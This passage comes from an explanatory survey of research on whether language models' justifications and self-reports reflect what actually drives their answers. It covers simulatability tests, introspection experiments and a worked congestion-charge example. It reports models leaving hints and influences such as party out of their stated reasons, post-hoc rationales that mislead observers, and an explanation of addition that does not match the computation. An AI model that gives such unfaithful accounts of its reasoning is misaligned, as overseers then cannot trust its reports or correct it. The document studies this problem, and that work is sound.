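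Language models wrote new questions related to each justification. People, or GPT-4 in one of the two tasks, then used the justification to infer how the model that gave it would answer, skipping any question it didn't settle. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the inference matched the model's real answer. For yes-or-no factual questions, it was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Justifications given before the answer were no more precise overall than those given after it.

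The precision of justifications had almost no correlation with how plausible people found them (0.012). Unreliable ratings can't fully explain this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. A researcher who keeps only the most convincing justifications should not expect them to predict the model's behaviour any better.

But precision doesn't measure how much the justifications helped, because Chen and colleagues did not have anyone predict the same answers without the justifications. The invented observer's 76% is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but only six points above the 70% the observer got without reading any justifications.

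### Eighteen models and 7,000 new cases

Mayne and colleagues included this baseline and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Developers have since released stronger models, but the 18 they tested are much more recent than those in most studies of justifications.

The models chose between two answers to questions from seven datasets. Three datasets covered medical conditions (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). The questions in the other four were whether an employee would soon quit, whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a bank customer had signed up for a term deposit, and which group of people a self-driving car whose brakes had failed should kill.

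If a language model invents the new cases for a test like this, some may be impossible. When the researchers tried the editing method from *Walk the Talk?* on the breast cancer data, one edit produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They therefore paired each case with another real record that differed in at most two features, and made sure the similar records they chose from had a mix of true outcomes. The car dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so the researchers generated pairs with the same types of people in different numbers. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

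Five models served as observers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows their average results for six of the 18 models.

| Model that gave the justifications | Correct without them | Correct with them | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
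| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

For all 18 models, the justifications helped predict the model's next answers. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalisation. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful justifications, but there was no clear trend with size among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

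Rewording the prompts did not significantly change the result for the one model on which this was tried, and different sets of observers ranked the 18 models similarly. For the Qwen models, justifications helped more than reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. The gain from justifications shrank as the new cases became less similar to the originals, as we would expect if a justification mainly describes how the model handles similar cases.

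Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied from run to run. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both models, so most of the shortfall from 100% had another cause.

A researcher with short justifications should expect smaller gains than the study found, for two reasons. The observers in the study also saw the model's own list of the most important factors, which makes the reasons easier to apply to a new case. The gains were also largest for the three weaker observers, at 11 or 12 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which predicted better to begin with, gained only about 5.

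The observers also predicted too many changes, an error that almost any justification might have reduced. When a model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the justification and 20.4% with it. A justification that makes the original answer sound well supported could have this effect even if it were wrong about what produced the answer.

### A model's own justifications compared with another model's

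To test whether any good justification would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's justification with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This replacement is close to the outsider's guess from earlier sections. The table gives the normalised gains for the best three models in each family, or for both Gemini models.

| Family | With its own justifications | With another family's | Difference (points) |
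|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own justifications helped more than another model's, and all five differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, badly paid saleswoman would soon quit. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude emphasised that her job and salary were poor for someone of her age and education. The employee in the new case had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly from the model's own justification and incorrectly from the other model's.

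The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. That may be right, but the difference could also arise without the model observing its own processing. If GPT-5.2 has learned to associate short tenure with quitting, the same association could produce both its justification and its next answer. Experiments that train known preferences into a model test self-knowledge more directly.

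A justification from another model family provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so an outsider who had seen only the case and the answer could have supplied most of what the observers learned. Some of it may still have been accurate, since models from different companies probably rely on many of the same features.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a reading-comprehension test with three small models. When an observer read the reasoning that Llama 3 8B had written before answering, its accuracy at predicting that model's next answers rose by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its accuracy on the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example from the paper, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when that office was founded.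 The observer had learned something about the passage, which would help it predict any competent model's answer.

In that study, justifications written after the answer raised the observer's score by only 2.8 to 4.5 points. Short justifications collected in this order may therefore not help much in predicting the model's next answers, although the order made little difference on the factual questions that Chen and colleagues used.

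### People gained confidence faster than accuracy

These two comparisons used language models as observers, not people like the researchers who read justifications. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they could read its justifications, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

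The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did well when the justification stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. One volunteer predicted that the model would call police work dangerous because its justification compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

The gain also depended on who wrote the new questions and how, ranging from −2 points for questions written by GPT-3.5 to 6 points for questions that added background facts. A single figure for how much justifications help is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the new questions.

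### How often justifications misled the observers

Mayne and colleagues call a justification highly misleading if all five observers predict the model's next answer wrongly after reading it. Across ten models, the share of such justifications ranges from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little unfair, because the definition includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the justification. The definition also excludes justifications that misled only three or four observers.

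The results were worst for the moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where the normalised gain across all models was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes cases. All four Gemma models had negative gains on these dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30.4%, so its justifications made the observers considerably worse at predicting whom it would save. In a separate trial with questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

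Predicted stances on a congestion charge are probably more like these questions than like a diagnosis of diabetes, so the averages of around 30% are a poor guide to how much justifications for stances can help predict the model's next answers.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car continue into a barrier, killing two male doctors and two other men inside it, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations. It chose to continue, and its justification was that a car should generally keep its course rather than swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, with a similar justification.

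### Useful justifications that leave out the main cause

Justifications can improve predictions on average and still omit important influences on the model's answers, as the experiments with hints and edits found. One reason is that a justification may correctly identify a factor of secondary importance. The observer in the invented example got 152 of the 200 new profiles right with the help of the justifications, none of which mentions party. Suppose half of the new residents are Democrats, and the model treats them all as it treated the original 400. An observer who simply predicted support for every Democrat and opposition for every Republican would get about 150 right, nearly as many as the observer who used the justifications.

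The average also depends on how often the omitted driver changes. Suppose only 20 of the new residents differ in party from the original resident they resemble.

| New profiles (invented data) | Number | Correct without justifications | Correct with justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party as the original | 180 | 126 | 146 |
| Different party | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 152 |

The observer reads that a Republican opposes the charge because she would have to pay to drive to work. The new resident is a Democrat who also drives to work. The observer therefore predicts opposition again, but the model predicts support. On the profiles where party changes, the justifications reduce the observer's accuracy from 70% to 30%, but there are too few of these profiles to cancel out the improvement on the others. A researcher should therefore report the change in accuracy separately for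 each detail that might influence the model's predictions.

In a similar real case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its justification gave her occupation as the dominant factor and didn't mention her race or marital status. The model was then asked about a black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. All five observers expected the same answer, but the model predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000. We can't tell which detail mattered because both changed at once, and we can't rule out chance because the model answered each case only once. Changing two details together tests the whole justification more realistically, but changing one at a time is better for finding out what it left out.

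In the income cases, the observers were more likely to all be wrong when education or occupation had changed, but not when race, sex or age had. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use relevant features, and are not hiding social bias. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak, because if a change of race seldom alters the answer, an observer who wrongly thinks race never matters will seldom make a mistake.

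### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

An observer can also learn something from a justification beyond the reason it states. Suppose the researcher hides party from the observer but not from the model, and each new resident has the same party as the original. One justification for opposition reads, "Yet another charge on people who work for a living." The observer thinks this sounds like a Republican. The new resident works from home and would never pay, so someone who took the stated reason seriously would predict support. The observer goes by the tone instead and correctly predicts opposition.

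This counts as a success for the justification, even though the reason it gave suggested the wrong answer. To see how common such cases are, the researcher can have another model rewrite every justification in the same flat style without changing the reasons, and then repeat the test. If the number of correct predictions falls from 152 to 142, tone probably accounted for most of the gain. People should compare some of the rewritten versions with the originals, in case the rewriting also removed reasons.

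Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful justification should help an observer predict the model's behaviour. Even if this is true, a justification can help without being faithful, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Hong and Roth are more careful, and say explicitly that justifications can improve predictions while being post-hoc.

### What should models get credit for?

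A model that predicts people's stances well and gives sensible reasons for them may seem to have explained why people hold those stances. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that it hasn't. The argument has five premises:

1. Predicting a decision, giving plausible reasons for it and explaining it are different achievements. An explanation has to identify something that actually produced or shaped the decision.
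2. Accurate predictions show that a model has captured patterns in what people choose, but not why they choose it. The same choices between gambles may fit a dislike of losses, a dislike of risk or a tendency to notice the most striking outcome.
3. Plausible reasons show that a model can write plausible reasons. People can do this even for choices they never made, as the experiment with swapped photographs found.
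4. Reasons that help a model make its predictions are better evidence, but still not enough. The model may not really have used them, and if it did, the person may have decided in some other way.
5. These kinds of evidence do not add up to an explanation, because a system that first predicted the choice and then made up a fitting story could supply all of them.

Wang concludes that models can predict stances, give plausible reasons and sometimes suggest hypotheses, but have not yet been shown to explain stances. To show that, a researcher would have to specify what the model is supposed to have identified, find evidence that a model merely inventing plausible reasons could not match, and limit the claim to the people and task studied. For the congestion charge, the researcher could survey real residents and offer a random half of them a refund. If cost explains their opposition, those offered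 the refund should oppose the charge less.

Wang says psychologists treat people's accounts of their own decisions as data that need checking. This is a reply to the objection that it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard than people, whose accounts are often post-hoc too.

The simulatability results support a better objection, to the fifth premise. Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's justifications with those of another model that had seen the same case and given the same answer. This second model was very like Wang's storyteller, since it could write convincing reasons for that answer. In all five families, its justifications helped observers predict the original model's answers less than the original model's own justifications did. The observers had to predict what the model would answer when the case changed, which is harder than judging whether a reason sounds right. A model's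 own justifications therefore contain some information about its decisions that a good story lacks, and treating them as merely plausible text seems too strict.

However, the objection works only for claims about the model, and Wang's real subject is claims about people. The advantage over the storyteller is also small. A gap of 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalised gain amounts to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred, and on the car dilemmas the gap was only 0.9 points.

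The researcher in the invented example could run the same comparison by giving the observer another model's justifications for the same 400 stances. But with 200 new profiles, an advantage of this size would be only about two more correct predictions, so the researcher would need several thousand profiles to distinguish it from chance.

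## Checking justifications against the model's internal workings

A model's own justifications helped observers slightly more than another model's did, which may or may not mean that models have some access to how they reach their answers. To find out, a researcher has to know what produced an answer. The researcher can train the model to base its answers on a known factor, then ask it to report that factor. Alternatively, the researcher can look for the factor in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text, and compare the findings with the justification.

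### What would count as access

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for saying that a model is aware of one of its internal states. The model's description of the state must be accurate. The description must also depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must run through the model's internal processing, not through text it has already written. Finally, the model must represent internally that it is in the state before it describes the state. A model may fail this last condition if researchers steer it towards the word "love" and ask for its thoughts. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the steering made that word more likely.

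An accurate justification therefore doesn't show that the model has access to what produced its answer. If the model writes "oppose" for a resident in the invented congestion-charge example and then correctly names cost as the reason, it may have inferred that reason only from the profile and the word "oppose", as an outsider would.

### Training in a known driver

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 tasks in which the model chose on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The two options in each task always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor space and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

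score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. A negative weight for ceiling height means that Macbeth likes low ceilings.

The models trained on 50 choices per character, without seeing the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

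| Correlation between reported weights and those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in preferences, reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

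The original models, which had not seen the choices, could not guess the weights, so the trained models' reports must reflect something they acquired in training. The researchers had the models practice on examples with the right weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. This practice also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into them. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found for people's reports of their own weights is about 0.80.

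These correlations could arise even if the models' reports contained information only about the direction of each preference, not its size. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a direction-only report correlates with them at 0.87 when every direction is right, and at about 0.54 when 81% are right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can report which way an attribute counts than that they can report how much.

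Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may have taught the models to describe him as someone who likes low ceilings, in which case the same training would have produced both the choice and the report. Common sense may explain much of the accuracy for preferences that the models already had. If a model assumes that Jean Valjean would want cheap cereal, another model that makes the same assumption could report the weight equally well.

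The study is still a good guide for collecting predicted stances, because choosing on Macbeth's behalf is much like answering on a resident's behalf. The models in the study had to give a number for every attribute, whereas a model writing a free-text justification can leave any of them out. Asking for a weight for each detail in a resident's description, including party, would help show whether the model can report party's influence at all.

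### Do models predict themselves better than others can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for self-knowledge by comparing a model with an outside model that had the same training data. They asked models to predict their own replies to hypothetical prompts, for example what the second letter would be if they had to continue a list of animals, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the real prompt in a separate conversation.

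Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so more training data didn't close the gap.

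In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about hypothetical answers. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly changed along with its behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the answer internally and then reading off its second letter. This would explain why they failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review in one step. But simulating an answer doesn't reveal the reasons for it. A model could use self-simulation to predict that it would answer "oppose" for a Republican nurse without being able to tell whether her party affected that answer.

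One of their tests is more relevant to the question of reasons. They trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, so Llama's advantage in predicting itself had disappeared.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to *Looking Inward* on the grounds that two models with different training data or learning tendencies may differ in how well they predict a given model for reasons unrelated to introspection. For example, Llama may predict Llama's behavior well because it shares the same habits. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a closely similar model. If the model still predicted itself better, similarity would be a much weaker explanation.

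### An addition done one way and described another

Asking a model to report an influence trained into it doesn't require examining its activations, but it can't reveal how the model reached an answer by its own methods. Researchers have traced these methods for some simple problems in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a now-outdated model. When it adds 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimates the sum at around 92. Another group works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95.

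When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the computation again in the conversation containing this question and found the same features behind the answer. The explanation was right that 6 and 9 mattered for the last digit, but according to the trace, the model roughly estimated the sum instead of carrying the 1.

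The model learned to add by being trained to produce correct sums, and learned to explain addition from human text, which describes the method taught in school. Nothing in its training makes the explanation match how it adds. Its explanations of predicted stances may well have the same problem, since human writing contains no descriptions of how a language model turns a profile into a stance.

A single sum can't show how common such mismatches are. The trace is also incomplete, because the method simplifies the model's computation. In related experiments, the researchers often had to alter features far beyond their normal levels to get striking effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

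### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey combined the two approaches by placing a known concept in the activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its processing, asked whether it detected anything, and added the pattern while the model processed the question.

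A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because an inserted pattern makes a model more likely to write the word, and the model could then answer yes only because the word was already in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the series of layers that process text. Anthropic's publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted concept, so the true rate is probably below 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained not to refuse requests, gave many. Inserting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain its successes.

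In one failed trial, with "ocean" inserted, the model replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The concept was affecting the reply even though the model did not report it. Stronger insertions made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

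If these rates held for predicted stances, a model's denials would tell us very little. Suppose a driver is present half the time, and the model reports it in 20% of those cases and never reports it when it is absent. An admission would then be conclusive, but a denial would lower the chance that the driver was present only from 50% to 44%. Blandfort and colleagues' results suggest that admissions are less reliable than this in practice.

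Lindsey also warns that most of what the model writes about an inserted thought may be made up. His experiment can verify that the model detected a thought and named it correctly, but not that the thought felt "overly intense". Detecting and naming may be partly separate abilities. A follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), scores them separately and tells the model in advance that half of the trials contain no inserted thought. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald whose title describes this kind of introspection as "content-agnostic". For justifications, naming the content matters most, because a researcher wants to know which consideration influenced the prediction.

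Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to post-hoc justification. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the word was intended. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations rather than judging only by whether the word fits the text. By contrast, people in the choice blindness experiments usually didn't notice that their chosen photographs had been swapped. A researcher could run a similar test on stances by putting "support" into the reply for a resident the model would have predicted to oppose the charge, then seeing whether the model calls the answer an accident or justifies it.

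### What a model can and cannot put into words

People can report some of what their brains do, such as planning to go shopping, but they can't observe most of it, such as the adjustments that keep them upright. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a longer paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for a similar division inside Claude models.

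For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They used these patterns to read off which words the model is disposed to produce at any point. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in this readout before the model named it. When they swapped the "soccer" pattern with the "rugby" pattern, the model named rugby.

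The researchers tested whether these word patterns are special by splitting the model's representation of each concept into the part made up of word patterns and the remainder. The word-pattern part was typically only 6–7% of the representation. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. That 5% effect disappeared when they prevented the remainder from reactivating the word patterns later in the model's processing. So a model may represent something in detail but be able to report only a small part of that representation.

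A further experiment shows that a model can use a property of a text without having the property's name available to report, and that the question it is given determines whether the name is available. The model read a passage set in the past, after one of two instructions. When it had to predict the next word, it chose one that fitted the tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the readout. It also used the tense when it had to say when the events took place, and this time "past" did appear.

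Party could work in the same way. The model might use everything that "Republican" implies to predict a stance without being disposed to mention party. A direct question about party might then reveal an influence that an open request for reasons misses. But in the tense experiment, the question came before the passage. Asking about party before the model reads the profile may therefore change how it processes the profile, while asking after the prediction may be too late to reveal how the model made it.

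In its basic form, the readout covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might show "Republican" or "expensive" but not "distrust of the city council". It is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete, so a word's absence doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the concept.

### Training models to explain their own computations

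In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainer models, including a copy of the target model, to predict the results of experiments on the target, which they left unchanged. Their hint task most closely resembles the problem of justifications. The target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. In a second task, the researchers replaced part of the target's activations for a sentence about Paris with those for a sentence about Rome, and the explainer had to predict the effect on the answer.

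| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Hint removed: fully correct | Activations replaced: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

About half of the hints changed the target's answer, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that models often leave hints out of their stated reasons. The trained copy's result suggests that models can learn to report some of what they leave out. It also conflicts with the test in *Looking Inward* in which models had no advantage in predicting whether hints would sway them. The studies used different models and hints, so it isn't clear when the advantage appears.

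A third task provides something like the near-twin comparison. The explainers described which inputs activate certain features of Llama 3.1 8B, and another model rated each description from 0 to 100 against a reference. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, about the same as its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues call the advantage "privileged access", but they also find that it grows with the similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's. On this task, being the same model as the target seems to matter less than having a similar design and training.

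The references in this task contain errors too. When the researchers scored descriptions by how well they predicted the feature's activity, the trained copy's descriptions did slightly better than the references it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3). A mismatch between a model's explanation and an internal measurement may therefore come from an error in the measurement. Li and colleagues still conclude that in high-stakes settings, researchers must always check such explanations against interpretability methods or experiments on the model.

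Training a model to explain itself could also change the behaviour being explained. The team that developed the word-pattern readout trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although it had not been trained on those uninterrupted responses. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate copy of the model to explain the answers, but then the explanation doesn't come from the model that gave the answer.

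### Looking for party in the congestion-charge example

None of these studies traces a political or moral stance inside a model and compares it with the reasons the model gives, and no other published study seems to either. Existing methods would be enough to attempt this comparison with the 400 invented residents.

The researcher could start by training three copies of the model so that party's influence on each copy's predictions is known. The first trains on example predictions in which party has a large weight, the second on predictions in which it has none, and the third on predictions in which Democrats are the ones who oppose the charge. The researcher then asks each copy for a justification and, in a separate conversation, for the weight of every detail. If the reported weights follow the training but the justifications never mention party, the model can report party's influence but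 omits it when it writes reasons. If neither follows the training, the model probably has no usable access to what drives its predictions. This test doesn't require access to the model's parameters, because companies sometimes let customers fine-tune their models, as OpenAI did with the two in *Self-Interpretability*.

To find how the model represents party, the researcher needs pairs of profiles that differ only in the party label. The researcher records the activations just before the model gives each stance and averages the difference over many pairs. This gives a party pattern, much as Lindsey obtained a pattern for "dust". A cost pattern could come from pairs with and without the refund. The researcher then runs the 200 Republican profiles with their text unchanged, but replaces the party part of the activations with the Democrats' average.

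| Change to the activations (invented data) | Predicted support among 200 Republicans |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Party pattern set to the Democrats' average | 140 |
| Cost pattern set to the average with a refund | 64 |
| Random pattern of the same size | 63 |

Changing the label in the text raised support among these residents to about 160, so a rise to 140 would mean that the pattern accounts for about 80% of the label's effect. The random pattern, which is the baseline, raises support almost as much as the cost pattern does.

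For the party label alone, this test adds little to editing the profiles, which is easier to do and to interpret. The test is more useful for finding where the model's reasons came from. The model opposed the charge for 140 of the Republicans and cited cost for 98 of them. The researcher keeps "oppose" in each reply, changes the party pattern only while the model writes the justification, and counts the mentions of cost again. If about 98 justifications still cite cost, the written answer and the rest of the profile are enough to produce that reason, as we would expect of a post-hoc justification. If the number falls to 50, party was also shaping the reason directly. The researcher can't distinguish these cases by only counting the reasons in the original replies, or by editing the profile in a way that also changes the stance.

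Like the edited label, the party pattern will probably include whatever else the model associates with Republicans, such as suburbs or a dislike of taxes. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer, or the model may have another route from party to stance that the change didn't affect. The researcher should therefore derive the pattern from one set of residents, test it on another at several layers and strengths, and read some of the replies to check that the changes haven't garbled them.

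Getting access to a model's internal workings is the harder problem. Lindsey's experiments and the word-pattern readout come from Anthropic, which can examine the inside of its own models. An outside researcher who collected the 400 justifications from a closed model would have to repeat the study on a downloadable one, such as Llama or Qwen. That model might rely on party less or mention it more, so the researcher would first have to check that it also predicts support for far more Democrats than Republicans and leaves party out of its reasons, since otherwise there would be no omission to explain.
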